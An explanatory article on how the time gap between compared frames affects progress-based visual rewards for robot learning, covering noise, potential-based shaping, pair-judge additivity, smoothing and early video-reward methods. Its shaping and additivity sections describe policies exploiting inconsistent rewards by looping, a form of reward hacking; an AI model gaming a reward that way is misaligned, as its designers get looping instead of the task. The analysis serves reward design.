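# How far apart in time should compared frames be? The choice of frame gap in progress-based visual rewards

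## Rewards computed by comparing two moments of the same attempt

A progress-based visual reward is a number that a robot receives during training. To compute it, a model compares two camera images of the same attempt and estimates how far the task advanced between them. The frame gap is the time, or the number of frames, between those images. The choice of gap affects how reliable the reward is and how precisely it can be linked to the actions that produced it.

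The running example is a robot arm that picks up a block and places it in a bowl. A camera films the attempt for 20 seconds at 10 frames per second, which gives 200 frames. The arm makes one small movement per frame.

### Reinforcement learning and the late success signal

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (here a camera frame), chooses an action (here a small movement of the arm) and gets a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total future reward. In this total, a reward k steps from now is usually multiplied by γ^k, where the discount γ is slightly below 1.

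The simplest reward for the block task is 1 when the block lies in the bowl and 0 at every other moment. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a signal of this kind because a person or a vision-language model can supply it easily, but describes it as far too sparse to train a policy efficiently. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 200 steps away is worth about 0.13 at the start. A bigger problem is that an untrained arm almost never gets the block into the bowl, and an attempt that lifts the block and drops it just beside the bowl gets the same 0 as one that never touches it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that a final signal cannot separate an action that helped from one that did nothing or undid earlier work. A single 1 at the end therefore gives very little information for credit assignment,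 the problem of working out which of the 200 actions caused the reward.

### Progress labels from the clock

A denser reward needs an estimate of progress, meaning how much of the task is done, usually on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the finish. Labeling every frame by hand is slow, but a frame's position in a video of a successful attempt can serve as its label, since later frames usually show more of the task done. Frame 50 of the block video gets the label 0.25, frame 100 gets 0.5, and the pair gets the difference, 0.25. This requires no annotation and no record of the arm's motor commands. Zhang and colleagues describe this use of time as the most common fully automatic way to make progress labels.

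The assumption behind time labels fails in ordinary situations. If the gripper hovers over the block for two seconds while it lines up, the frames barely change, but the labels climb by 0.1. If it drops the block and picks it up again, the labels keep climbing through the drop. *UR-VC* (2026), which proposes a correction for time labels, also describes a mismatch between videos. A quick demonstrator may hold the block a third of the way through the recording and a slow one two thirds of the way through, so the same physical state gets two different labels. Subtracting time labels ten frames apart also gives 10/200, or 0.05, everywhere in the block video, whatever the arm was doing. A useful reward has to come from a model that has been trained on many videos and has learned what the frames have in common. *UR-VC* makes this explicit by pooling the labels of matching states across attempts.

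Errors caused by back-and-forth motion are harder to fix by pooling. Liu and colleagues describe a hand that reaches towards a drawer and later pulls back past the same spot. The two images look identical, but one is four steps from the goal and the other is one step away, so a model given single frames predicts about 2.5, the average. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) describes a more extreme test, in which a progress monitor was trained on a mirrored sequence of motion. Its predictions did not correlate with the labels, even though it also received the step number as input. The paper concludes that time labels are valid exactly when progress only rises and no two moments of the attempt look alike.

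Lost progress may matter little in clean demonstrations, but a robot in training does not produce clean demonstrations. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) annotated real-robot attempts by learned policies, marking which task conditions held at each moment. Over half of the attempts lost progress at least once. The usual test of a progress model, value-order correlation (VOC), can miss these losses entirely. It measures, from -1 to 1, how closely predicted progress follows the true order of the frames. In the same study, a control that used only elapsed time scored a perfect 1.000 on VOC but detected none of the losses.

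*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) uses richer labels than elapsed time. Each stage of a task has a fixed share of the total progress, and the label rises evenly within the stage. Where an annotator has marked a mistake, the label falls, no faster than it had been rising, and then rises again. People have to mark the stages and the mistakes, which is work that time-based labels were meant to avoid.

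### Two ways to score a change

A per-frame progress model scores each frame separately, and the reward is the difference between two scores. If frame 80 scores 0.40 and frame 90 scores 0.46, the reward is 0.06. A pair judge takes both frames together and outputs the 0.06 reward directly, without having to score either frame on its own. Some models of both kinds also take the instruction, a goal image or earlier frames as input.

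The two methods differ in whether their changes add up consistently. With per-frame scores, the changes from frame 80 to 90 and from 90 to 100 always sum to the change from 80 to 100, because the score of frame 90 cancels. A pair judge's estimates for the two shorter intervals may not add up to its estimate for the whole interval. Zhang and colleagues consider comparison before and after an action a natural fit for reinforcement learning, but they warn that errors can accumulate when a system infers total progress from a long chain of such comparisons.

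A pair judge can also give a movement and its reverse scores that don't cancel out. If it gives +0.06 for moving the block towards the bowl and only -0.04 for moving it back, every round trip earns 0.02, and the arm could repeat the trip indefinitely. Training on pairs in both orders makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Potential-based shaping

The danger of paying for round trips is much older than visual rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again instead of trying to win. The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They add to the task reward the quantity

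γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Here s is the state before the action and s' the state after it. A state is the full situation of robot and objects, of which a camera frame shows only a part. Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state, and in this setting it would be the progress score. γ is the same discount that the learner applies to future rewards. They proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other form of addition may change it unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Liu and colleagues write the formula with the signs reversed, because their potential counts the distance still to go.)

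Without the discount, if the block task passes through progress scores of 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the differences are +0.3, -0.1, +0.4 and +0.4. They add up to 1, the final score minus the first, because every score in between cancels. A detour adds gains and losses of equal size, so the total is the net progress whatever path the arm took. With the discount, the sum over T steps is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which also depends only on the first and last states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that single steps around a loop may still earn positive rewards, even though the cancellation prevents looping from raising the total.

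The reward has to include losses as well as gains. If it counts only gains, the four steps above earn 1.1 instead of 1, and an arm that moves the block back and forth can earn even more. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculated this effect for an agent in a small grid world. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells earned a discounted total of about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal. They then trained agents with the gains-only bonus in 20 runs, and none learned the task.

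Their analysis also splits the shaping formula into two parts: the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s), and a term (γ − 1)Φ(s') that applies at every step, even when nothing moves. In the block task, with γ at 0.99, the second term is −0.005 halfway through, which cancels the average progress per frame of 1/200, or +0.005. An arm working at average speed would therefore receive roughly zero reward at the halfway mark and slightly negative reward after it. The best policy is still the same, but these low rewards may affect a learning algorithm that works from noisy individual rewards.

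*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step remains to do this after the last one. The potential must therefore be zero in every state that ends the attempt. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gives the final, successful step a loss of nearly 1, which the success reward has to outweigh. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) uses a scale from -1 to 0 instead, so a finished task already has a potential of zero. But if a failure also ends the attempt, its potential must be zero too, so the step into failure earns a bonus. Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw a version of this in grids with lava, where one such potential more than doubled the deaths early in training.

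Visual reward systems often leave out the discount factor γ. Liu and colleagues, for example, reward the robot with the pair judge's unmodified output for two neighbouring frames. Strictly, the guarantee doesn't cover this. A learner that discounts at 0.99 and receives plain differences gains 0.1 for a step forward and loses only 0.099 for the step back, which leaves a small net gain. The inconsistencies of a learned pair judge seem likely to matter more.

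With perfect scores, comparing the block video every frame gives 200 small rewards and comparing it every second gives 20 larger ones, but because of the cancellation both sets add up to 1. Any reason to prefer one gap must therefore come from errors in the scores or from how the rewards are spread over the actions.

### Three choices and two units

"The gap" can refer to several design decisions, and papers do not always keep them apart.

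The training gap is the distance between the two frames in each example used to train a judge. It often varies between examples. *Progress Predicts Policy* draws it from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 30 steps of its model, and Liu and colleagues allow any two frames of a video. The scoring gap is the distance between the two frames that the trained judge compares to produce a reward. Liu and colleagues set it to one frame. A per-frame progress model trained on single labelled frames has no training gap, but subtracting one of its scores from another still involves a scoring gap.

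Separate from both is the number of actions that share one reward. Many robot policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the arm executes before it observes again, and a system may give the whole chunk one reward. The scoring gap does not settle this number. A designer could compare each frame with the one a second earlier and do so after every movement. The scoring gap would be ten frames, yet each action would have its own reward, with neighbouring rewards covering mostly the same stretch of video. (Their sum would then count most changes ten times.)

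Converting a gap in frames to seconds requires the frame rate. One frame is a tenth of a second in the block video. *Grana* (2026), which uses progress to decide which recorded actions a robot should imitate, gives both the gap and the frame rate, and one frame there is a thirtieth of a second. Liang and colleagues score changes at one frame per second, so their neighbouring frames would be ten frames apart in the block video. *Progress Predicts Policy* counts its gaps in model steps, each of which may span several camera frames, so the conversion also requires the number of frames per step.

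The amount of progress in a fixed number of seconds also varies. The task may advance by a fifth in the second when the block drops into the bowl and not at all during a second of hovering over it. If a slower arm takes 40 seconds over the same job, it makes half as much progress per second on average. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which uses progress models to evaluate robots, reports that the vast majority of frame pairs in dense robot video show only minute changes. In *Grana*'s toy-airplane task, which has nine subtasks, an action by the robot's own policy receives full weight once estimated progress rises by about 0.0006 from one frame to the next. A model that compares frames this close together has to correctly judge differences of less than a thousandth of the task.

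A longer gap between frames makes the change easier for the judge to see, but it ties the reward less closely to any one action. Two frames taken close together look almost the same, so a slight misreading can outweigh the real change, and the robot may be rewarded for the judge's mistakes. Frames taken far apart differ clearly, but the arm has taken many actions between them, some useful and some not, and all of those actions receive the same reward.

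## What a longer gap gains and what it costs

### Signal and noise in a single comparison

Suppose a per-frame progress model scores the block video, and the task advances by the same amount, m, in every frame. Two frames that are k frames apart then differ by km in true progress. Each score has an error with a standard deviation of σ. The reward is one score minus another, so it contains two errors. If these are independent, their variances add up to 2σ², and the reward's error has a standard deviation of σ√2.

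The noise, σ√2, does not depend on the gap, so a comparison over 40 frames is as noisy as one over a single frame, but the change to detect is 40 times as large. The signal-to-noise ratio, km/(σ√2), grows in proportion to the gap.

The block task takes 200 frames, so m is 0.005. Let σ be 0.05, which means that a typical score is off by a twentieth of the task. This value is an illustration, like the other invented numbers in the examples below, and not a measurement of any system. The error of the reward is then about 0.071. If the errors follow a bell curve, a one-frame comparison gets the sign right about 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. At 10 frames the figure is 76%, at 20 frames 92% and at 40 frames 99.8%. The size of the reward improves as well. At one frame the typical error is 14 times the true change, and at 40 frames it is about a third of it. (On RoboPulse, a benchmark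 covered later, most judges are also more accurate on larger changes.)

*PRM-as-a-Judge* uses the same 2σ² to detect when a robot has stalled. The scores jitter even when nothing in the scene moves, so the paper sets a threshold that jitter alone would cross only 1% of the time. The threshold is about 3.6σ, or 0.18 in the block example, and a robot working steadily takes about 36 frames to make that much progress.

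Any such threshold has to be set for a particular gap. The same paper rejected a metric that measures the share of steps in which progress rises by more than a fixed amount. Under that metric, a smooth rise from 0 to 1 scores perfectly when it is divided into few steps and zero when it is divided into many. With a threshold of 0.01, none of the block video's one-frame steps would count as progress, but all of its ten-frame steps would.

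### Errors that neighbouring frames share

Independence is a convenient assumption, but it is probably wrong for frames a tenth of a second apart. They are almost the same image, so a shadow that misleads the model in one frame will usually mislead it in the next. If ρ(k) is the correlation between the errors of two frames k apart, the variance of the difference becomes

2σ²(1 − ρ(k)).

The higher the correlation between the two frames' errors, the more error cancels in the subtraction. Correlation is highest between close frames, so short gaps benefit most. Suppose it is 0.99 for neighbouring frames and shrinks by the same factor with each further frame. The error of a one-frame comparison then drops from 0.071 to 0.007, and its sign is right 76% of the time. With independent errors, reaching that rate took a ten-frame gap. A ten-frame comparison is right about 99% of the time, so going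 to 40 frames gains almost nothing. With a correlation of 0.9 the improvement is much smaller, and the sign is right 59% of the time at one frame and 81% at ten.

The gap a progress model needs therefore depends mainly on how fast its error changes over the course of a video, and little on its average error. A designer could measure this rate of change on videos with trustworthy labels by computing the error in the progress differences at several gaps.

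Some errors cancel at every gap. If an unusual camera position adds 0.1 to every score in an attempt, the differences between scores don't change. Other errors grow with the gap. *PRM-as-a-Judge* describes an insertion task in which the object disappears from view as it enters a cavity, so a score based on appearance can fall while the task progresses. A gap that starts before the insertion and ends when it finishes includes the entire false drop. If an error drifts at a steady rate, it grows with k as the real change does, and no choice of gap improves the ratio between them.

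### The dropped block

The calculation so far assumed that every frame brings progress. Now suppose the block slips from the gripper. It falls ten centimetres in about a seventh of a second, so at 10 frames per second the drop takes one or two frames. For simplicity, let it take one frame and cost 0.1, while every other frame still gains 0.005. The true change over a stretch of k frames that contains the drop is

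(k − 1) × 0.005 − 0.1.

The table sets this beside the earlier result, with independent errors and σ at 0.05 again.

| Scoring gap (frames) | Steady progress: reward has the right sign | Stretch with the drop: true change | Stretch with the drop: reward is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | −0.100 | 92% |
| 10 | 76% | −0.055 | 78% |
| 20 | 92% | −0.005 | 53% |
| 40 | 99.8% | +0.095 | 9% |

At a gap of 21 frames, the ordinary gains exactly cancel the loss from dropping the block. At 40 frames the reward is usually positive, and correctly so, because the task is further along at the end of the stretch than at its start. A more accurate judge would not help, because with no error at all the 40-frame reward for dropping the block would be positive every time.

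The one-frame comparison does badly on slow, steady progress but detects the drop 92% of the time, because a drop is a large, sudden change. A short gap is therefore less of a handicap in tasks where most progress and most failures happen suddenly, such as when a grasp closes or a part snaps into place.

A longer gap also makes it harder to single out a mistaken action. If the system scores every 40 frames and gives all 40 actions the same reward, the action that opened the gripper receives as much as each of the 39 that moved the task forward. Scoring after every frame with overlapping 40-frame gaps doesn't fix this, because 40 consecutive gaps span the drop. The mistaken action and the 39 harmless actions after it each get 0.095 instead of the usual 0.2.

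A learner can still find the mistake by comparing many attempts, because stretches with a drop receive 0.105 less reward than stretches without one. But the other 39 actions also vary from attempt to attempt. If each of them adds independent variation with standard deviation s, the variance of the reward is 2σ² + (k − 1)s². This variance grows with the gap, while the drop lowers the reward by 0.105 at every gap.

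The signal km grows with k because it adds up k actions that all push in the same direction. This makes a stretch of behaviour easier to judge, but not the immediate effect of any single action within it. The larger signal is therefore useful to a policy that varies its behaviour in whole stretches, for instance by choosing an action chunk and executing all of it, but mostly not to one that varies a single movement at a time.

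Consequences that take time to appear are an exception. If the gripper closes off-centre and the block slips out two seconds later, a one-frame comparison at the moment of the grasp shows nothing wrong. A gap of more than 20 frames spans both the grasp and the slip. With a shorter gap, the learner has to connect the slip to the grasp through the later rewards in its total.

### Why single actions matter less as steps get shorter

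The weak signal at short gaps has a counterpart in the learning algorithm. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, asked what happens when a robot observes and acts more often, for example 50 times per second instead of 10. Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then carrying on with the policy. They pick the action with the highest Q. The corresponding value of the state itself, without a choice of action, is V(s). Tallec and colleagues proved that, for steps of length δt,

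Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt).

The O(δt) term means that the effect of the chosen action shrinks at least in proportion to the time step. A wrong movement that lasts a hundredth of a second leaves the robot almost where it was, and the next action can correct it. In the limit as δt goes to zero, Q contains no information about which action is better. When δt is small but not zero, an estimation error much larger than δt is likely to scramble the ranking of the actions. In the paper's experiments, two standard algorithms that learn Q collapsed when the time steps became small.

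Their remedy learns the rescaled advantage (Q − V)/δt, which approaches a useful limit instead of zero as the step length δt shrinks. They also adjusted exploration and learning rates to the step length, and the resulting algorithm performed similarly over a wide range of step lengths. This helps with the learner's own errors, but it cannot correct a reward that comes from a misread image. Dividing a one-frame reward by the frame's duration enlarges the misreading and the real change by the same factor, so the reward has the wrong sign just as often.

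The proof assumes that the world responds smoothly to actions, but contact between objects often isn't smooth. A single action during contact can still have a large effect, as when loosening the grip slightly makes the block fall.

Tallec and colleagues also point out that the discount has to change with the step length. As a rule of thumb, a learner with discount γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. A γ of 0.99 gives 100 steps, or 10 seconds in the block video. At 30 frames per second, the same γ covers only 3.3 seconds, and keeping the 10 seconds requires a γ of about 0.9967. A system that makes one decision for every ten frames of the block video at its original rate would look 100 seconds ahead unless the designer lowers γ. An experiment that changes the gap and the decision rate together without adjusting γ therefore also changes how many seconds ahead the learner looks.

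### Multi-step returns

A learner can also lengthen the comparison on its own side. Many algorithms improve their estimate of V(s₀), the value of the current state, by adding up the next k rewards and then using the existing estimate for the state they reach:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k V(s_k).

This is a k-step return. If the rewards are one-frame differences from a per-frame model and the discount is close to 1, this sum reduces to roughly Φ(s_k) − Φ(s₀). A learner with ten-step returns then compares frames ten apart, even though each reward compares only adjacent frames. So two systems with the same scoring gap can behave quite differently if their learners use returns of different lengths.

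The best length for such a return is an old question. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *Bias-Variance Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, gave the first rigorous upper bound on the error. In their setup the learner updates its values in rounds, and each round uses n fresh attempts from every state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error after a round is at most

(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) × √(3 log(k/δ)/n) + γ^k × (error before the round).

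The left term comes from the randomness of the k rewards and grows with k. The right term comes from the old estimate, which matters less when the return is longer. Kearns and Singh plot the bound for 3,000 attempts per state, a γ of 0.9 and a δ of 0.1. From a starting error of 1, one round lowers the bound to about 0.95 for k = 1 and about 0.76 for k = 25. After many rounds, the bound settles lower for k = 1 (near 0.48) than for k = 25 (near 0.74). For a fixed, moderate number of rounds, an intermediate k gives the lowest bound, and the best k falls as training continues. A small simulation on a ring of five states showed the same pattern, and reducing k over time did better than any fixed k they tried.

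Choosing a frame gap is similar to choosing the length of a k-step return, in that both too short and too long cause problems, but the terms of the two tradeoffs do not match one to one. In a k-step return, each extra reward adds randomness, so longer returns are noisier. Comparing two per-frame scores cancels the errors in between, so the error doesn't grow with the gap, but a longer gap makes credit assignment worse. It seems plausible that a reward system could also start with a long gap and shorten it as the policy becomes more precise, but the bound does not establish this.

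Another option is to average comparisons over several frame gaps. In *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, Daley, White and Machado (2024) proved that a weighted average of returns of different lengths always has lower variance than the single n-step return that shrinks old errors at the same guaranteed rate. Averaging frame gaps might help for a similar reason, though less than one would hope, because all the comparisons that end at the current frame share the error in that frame's score, and averaging doesn't reduce that shared error.

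### How errors add up over an attempt

The errors discussed so far are in single rewards, but a learner with a long horizon responds to the sum of many. The two kinds of judge differ sharply once their rewards are summed.

With a per-frame model, the scores between the first and last frames cancel in the total, along with their errors. The total over the block video therefore contains only the errors of the first and last frames, about 0.071, whether the system makes 5 comparisons or 200. Each individual reward is still as noisy as before. If the model scores frame 90 too high, the reward for the comparison ending there is too large, and the next reward is too small by the same amount. Adding up several rewards removes most of this error, but a learner that reacts to one reward at a time gets all of it.

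The model's mistakes cannot change the best policy either, provided that the model always gives the same score to the same state and the system uses the full shaping formula from the previous section, with zero potential at the end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that this holds however wrong the potential is. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why it holds for attempts that never end. The shaped total differs from the original total only by the potential of the starting state, which the policy cannot influence. A bad potential can still slow learning.

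A pair judge doesn't score frames individually, so there are no shared score errors to cancel when its comparisons are added up. If each comparison has an independent error with standard deviation e, the total over N comparisons has an error with standard deviation e√N. With e at 0.05, comparing each frame of the block video with the next gives 200 pairs and a total error of 0.71, which is most of the progress in the whole task. A ten-frame gap gives 20 pairs and an error of 0.22, and a 40-frame gap gives 5 pairs and an error of 0.11.

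A constant bias is worse than random error because it grows with N instead of √N. If the judge scores every change 0.005 too high, the total error is 0.025 over 5 pairs, 0.1 over 20 and 1.0 over 200. With 200 pairs, an arm that never moves would receive as much reward as one that finishes the task. A judge that compares neighbouring frames therefore needs its scores to average very close to zero when nothing happens.

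These figures use the same judge error for every gap, but the real error is unlikely to be constant. A large mistake is less likely when two frames are nearly identical, and a judge trained on many such pairs, with labels near zero, will tend to output values near zero. To match the total error of the ten-frame gap, the one-frame comparisons would need an error of about 0.016 instead of 0.05. In general, shortening the gap does not increase the total error if e falls in proportion to √k. Whether a given judge's error falls this much has to be measured, and it probably depends on the training gap as much as on the scoring gap.

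### Additivity and paying for circles

*PRM-as-a-Judge* treats the difference between the two kinds of judge as a matter of principle. It requires that for any three moments of an attempt, the change from the first to the third equals the sum of the two changes in between:

S(x₀, x₂) = S(x₀, x₁) + S(x₁, x₂).

The paper calls this property macro-consistency, and mathematicians usually call it additivity. It implies that comparing a frame with itself gives zero and that swapping two frames flips the sign, but a judge can satisfy both conditions without being additive. In the block task, suppose a judge gives +0.10 when the block moves from the table to the air, +0.10 from the air to above the bowl, and −0.15 from above the bowl back to the table, with exact opposites for the reverse moves. One round trip earns 0.05, so twenty trips earn as much, before discounting, as finishing the task, although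 the block ends each trip where it began. Training on every pair in both orders makes each pair consistent with its own reverse, but it doesn't guarantee that the three pairs are consistent with each other.

Additivity rules this out completely, and the proof is short. Choose any reference moment x* and define the potential of every other moment as its comparison with the reference, Φ(x) = S(x*, x). Additivity says that

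S(x*, x₂) = S(x*, x₁) + S(x₁, x₂),

and moving one term to the other side gives S(x₁, x₂) = Φ(x₂) − Φ(x₁). So an additive pair judge is a per-frame model in disguise, and a per-frame model is always additive. If additivity fails for even one set of three moments, no set of per-frame scores can reproduce the judge's answers.

The proof also suggests a fix, which is to compare every frame with one fixed anchor frame, such as the first, and subtract the results. The rewards are then additive by construction. But the gap to the anchor grows during the attempt, so the judge has to estimate small late changes by comparing very different images.

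Without additivity, the total reward depends on the gap. In the example above, a system that scores the block on the table and then above the bowl records a gain of +0.15. A system that also scores the frame in the air records +0.20 for the same motion. *PRM-as-a-Judge* calls this scale drift and notes that it can accumulate as more intermediate frames are added. Switching from a ten-frame gap to a one-frame gap, or installing a faster camera, would change what the robot learns to prefer even if the judge's answer for each pair of frames stayed the same. Additivity doesn't make a judge correct, though, and the paper notes that a per-frame model can be perfectly consistent and still misjudge physical progress.

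Inconsistent loops are more dangerous in reinforcement learning than they would be if error grew as e√N. That formula applies to independent errors, which partly cancel. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same pair of images, so if the output is too high, the excess grows in proportion to the number of times the arm repeats the loop. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward, so the policy will tend to find such a loop if it is easy to reach.

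### Smoothing is a longer gap under another name

A designer who finds one-frame rewards too noisy may prefer to smooth them and leave the gap alone. For a per-frame model this changes less than it seems to. The average of the last k one-frame changes is

[(Φ_t − Φ_(t−1)) + (Φ_(t−1) − Φ_(t−2)) + … + (Φ_(t−k+1) − Φ_(t−k))] / k.

Averaging k consecutive one-frame rewards cancels the scores in between and leaves (Φ_t − Φ_(t−k))/k, which is the k-frame comparison divided by k. It has the same signal-to-noise ratio as the longer gap and the same effect on credit. A paper that reports a one-frame gap with ten-frame smoothing is therefore using a gap of ten. With this smoothing, the drop of 0.1 becomes ten consecutive rewards of −0.0055. Smoothing the scores with a moving average first and then subtracting neighbours gives the same expression. An exponential average, in which older changes count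 less, amounts to a weighted mixture of gaps.

This kind of smoothing wastes information because, as the formula shows, it computes eleven scores and uses only two. Averaging several scores at each end is better. With five frames around each end and ten frames between the centres, the error falls from 0.071 to 0.032, and the sign is right 94% of the time instead of 76%. However, the frames span 14 steps instead of 10, and the improvement depends on the errors being at least partly independent from frame to frame.

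For a pair judge, smoothing and a longer gap have different effects. With e at 0.05, averaging ten one-frame outputs gives a signal of 0.005 and an error of 0.016, so the sign is right about 62% of the time. A direct comparison over ten frames, with the same error e, has a signal of 0.05 and is right 84% of the time. The direct comparison is more accurate because the judge makes one error instead of ten. This advantage disappears if the judge's error at ten frames is more than about three times its error at one frame.

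### Overlapping comparisons need a memory

Giving the robot the k-frame comparison Φ_t − Φ_(t−k) after every movement provides a reward for each action and keeps the good signal of the long gap. But the reward now depends on an earlier frame outside the current transition. Suppose k = 10 and two attempts have reached the same frame, with a score of 0.5. In one, the arm has just picked up the block, and the score ten frames ago was 0.3. In the other, the arm has been hovering for a second, and the score was already 0.5. The same next movement receives a reward of about 0.2 in the first attempt and about zero in the second. A learner that is given only the current frame cannot distinguish the two attempts, so it will treat the difference as noise or attribute it to the latest action.

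The shaping guarantee in its original form doesn't cover this reward, because it requires a potential that depends on the state alone. The reward does have the right form for a different potential. Let Ψ_t be the sum of the last k scores. From one frame to the next this sum gains Φ_t and loses Φ_(t−k), so

Ψ_t − Ψ_(t−1) = Φ_t − Φ_(t−k).

Apart from the discount, the overlapping reward is potential-based shaping with Ψ, which is a function of recent history. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the guarantee survives when the potential takes the history of visited states as its input. For the learner's value estimates to make sense, its input has to contain that history as well. With a ten-frame gap this means the last ten scores, and not only the score ten frames ago, because the scores in between will enter the next nine rewards.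 (Liu and colleagues suggest a window of past frames for a related problem, to help the judge separate moments that look alike.)

A longer gap gives too little reward for progress at the end of an attempt, including the step that completes the task. With a ten-frame gap, each one-frame change counts in ten consecutive rewards unless the attempt stops first. If the block falls into the bowl in the last frame and raises progress by 0.1, that gain adds 0.1 to the total reward, while the same gain halfway through adds 1.0. A system can correct this by continuing to give rewards for nine frames after the finish, or by making the separate success reward large enough.

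None of this arises when the system gives a reward and the policy makes a decision only once every k frames. The two compared frames are then consecutive states for the learner, and the ordinary formula applies with γ^k in place of γ. However, the actions within each stretch of k frames no longer receive separate rewards.

### Motion that repeats with the gap

Comparing two frames gives no information about the path between them. This usually matters little, except when motion repeats. Suppose the arm lifts the block and lowers it again once per second, which is every ten frames. With a ten-frame gap, the two images always show the arm at the same point in the cycle. The judge correctly reports no change each time, so neither the lifting nor the lowering receives any reward. The same happens with any cycle whose length divides the gap, such as five frames or two. A total of zero is fair for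 a motion that achieves nothing, but the learner gets no signal that half of the movements were useful and the other half undid them.

When a cycle almost matches the gap, the effect depends on which is longer. If the cycle takes nine frames, the score ten frames ago equals the score one frame ago, so the ten-frame comparison gives the latest one-frame change. If the cycle takes eleven frames, the score ten frames ago equals the score one frame ahead. The reward is then Φ_t − Φ_(t+1), the coming change with its sign reversed. The arm gets a negative reward just before it lifts the block and a positive reward just before it lowers it. The same effect makes a spoked wheel seem to turn backwards on film.

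In some tasks, a longer gap helps by removing repeated motion from the comparison. When a robot wipes a table, its arm swings back and forth, so neighbouring frames differ mainly in the arm's position, which is unrelated to how clean the table is. Frames taken one full back-and-forth stroke apart show the arm in the same place, and any visible difference between them is more likely to be dirt that has been wiped away.

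## Early video rewards, 2018 to 2024: fixed windows, checkpoints and neighbouring frames

The first video rewards were based on how similar a robot's images were to those in a demonstration, rather than on a direct estimate of progress. To measure similarity, researchers trained an embedding, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar moments end up close together and different moments far apart. The training labels came from the frames' timing, so the designer had to decide how far apart in time two frames could be and still count as the same moment.

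### Time-Contrastive Networks

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, which appeared at a robotics conference in 2018, settled this with two fixed lengths. They train on three frames at a time: a frame a, a frame p that should count as alike, and a frame n that should count as different. The embedding f has to satisfy

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖².

The 0.2 here is a distance between embeddings, not a time. In the single-camera version, p lies within 0.2 seconds of a, and n lies more than 0.4 seconds away. The block video runs at 10 frames per second, so these limits are two and four frames. Sermanet and colleagues chose both lengths empirically and gave no results for other values.

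The same window can be too long for one part of a video and too short for another. The frames just before and after the block's fall fit into one 0.2-second window, so training pulls together two images of very different situations. While the gripper hovers for two seconds, frames half a second apart show nearly the same scene, but training pushes them apart. The network can only separate them by something irrelevant, such as a moving shadow.

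Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, describe the window size as a sensitive setting that needs tuning. They also trained a time-contrastive embedding on videos of a game in which the player fetches a key and walks back to the start. The player passes through the same places in both directions, so the embeddings of the two halves should be partly similar, but those of the whole trip fell along a single curve. One would expect this from a rule that treats every frame outside the window as different, however similar it looks.

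Sermanet and colleagues use the window only in training. Their reward compares the robot's image at time t with the demonstrator's image at the same time t, and it falls as the distance between the two embeddings grows. It never compares two moments of the robot's own attempt, so there is no scoring gap. The robot has to keep pace with the demonstration, because if it makes the right movement a second late, the reward compares that movement with the wrong frame.

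Their preferred version uses two cameras and takes the matching frame p from the other camera at the same instant, which reduces the window for similar frames to zero. With this embedding and one video of a person pouring, a robot arm learned to pour beads reliably after 10 rounds of 10 attempts. It failed with the single-camera embedding, which was trained on the same recordings. In a test that matched the stages of two pouring videos, the error was 28.1% for random guesses, 25.8% for the single-camera embedding and 18.8% for the two-camera embedding. The second camera also trains the network to ignore the viewpoint, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from shrinking the window.

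The method gave a real robot a dense reward without hand labels. However, most videos are filmed with only one camera, and from those a network trained on a single boundary between "near" and "far" learns very little about longer distances.

### Atari checkpoints

Aytar and colleagues replaced that boundary with six classes. Their network receives two frames of a video and predicts how far apart they are: 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 or 21–200 frames. They equate 9,000 frames with 10 minutes, which implies 15 frames per second, so the last class extends to about 13 seconds.

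The classes are narrow at short range because a difference of one frame is visible there, for example when a character is in mid-jump. Distances of 150 and 151 frames can't be told apart, and a wide class means the network doesn't have to distinguish them. Training picks a class first and then a distance within it. If all six classes are equally likely, two thirds of the pairs are at most four frames apart. Drawing the distance evenly from 0 to 200 would put only 2.5% of the pairs in that range.

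To measure the quality of an embedding, they took a frame from one video, found its nearest match in a second video, and then found that match's nearest frame in the first. The round trip succeeded if it ended within one frame of where it began. The six-class embedding succeeded for 42.0% of frames, compared with 32.2% for a tuned time-contrastive embedding and 30.5% for plain pixel distance. Adding a similar task that matches frames with the game's sound raised the six-class embedding's success rate to 44.2%. They did not try other class boundaries.

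Aytar and colleagues base the reward on checkpoints in one video of a human player, not on the distance classifier. They place a checkpoint every 16 frames, or about once a second. The agent receives 0.5 when the embedding of its current image is similar enough to that of the next checkpoint or the one after it, and nothing otherwise.

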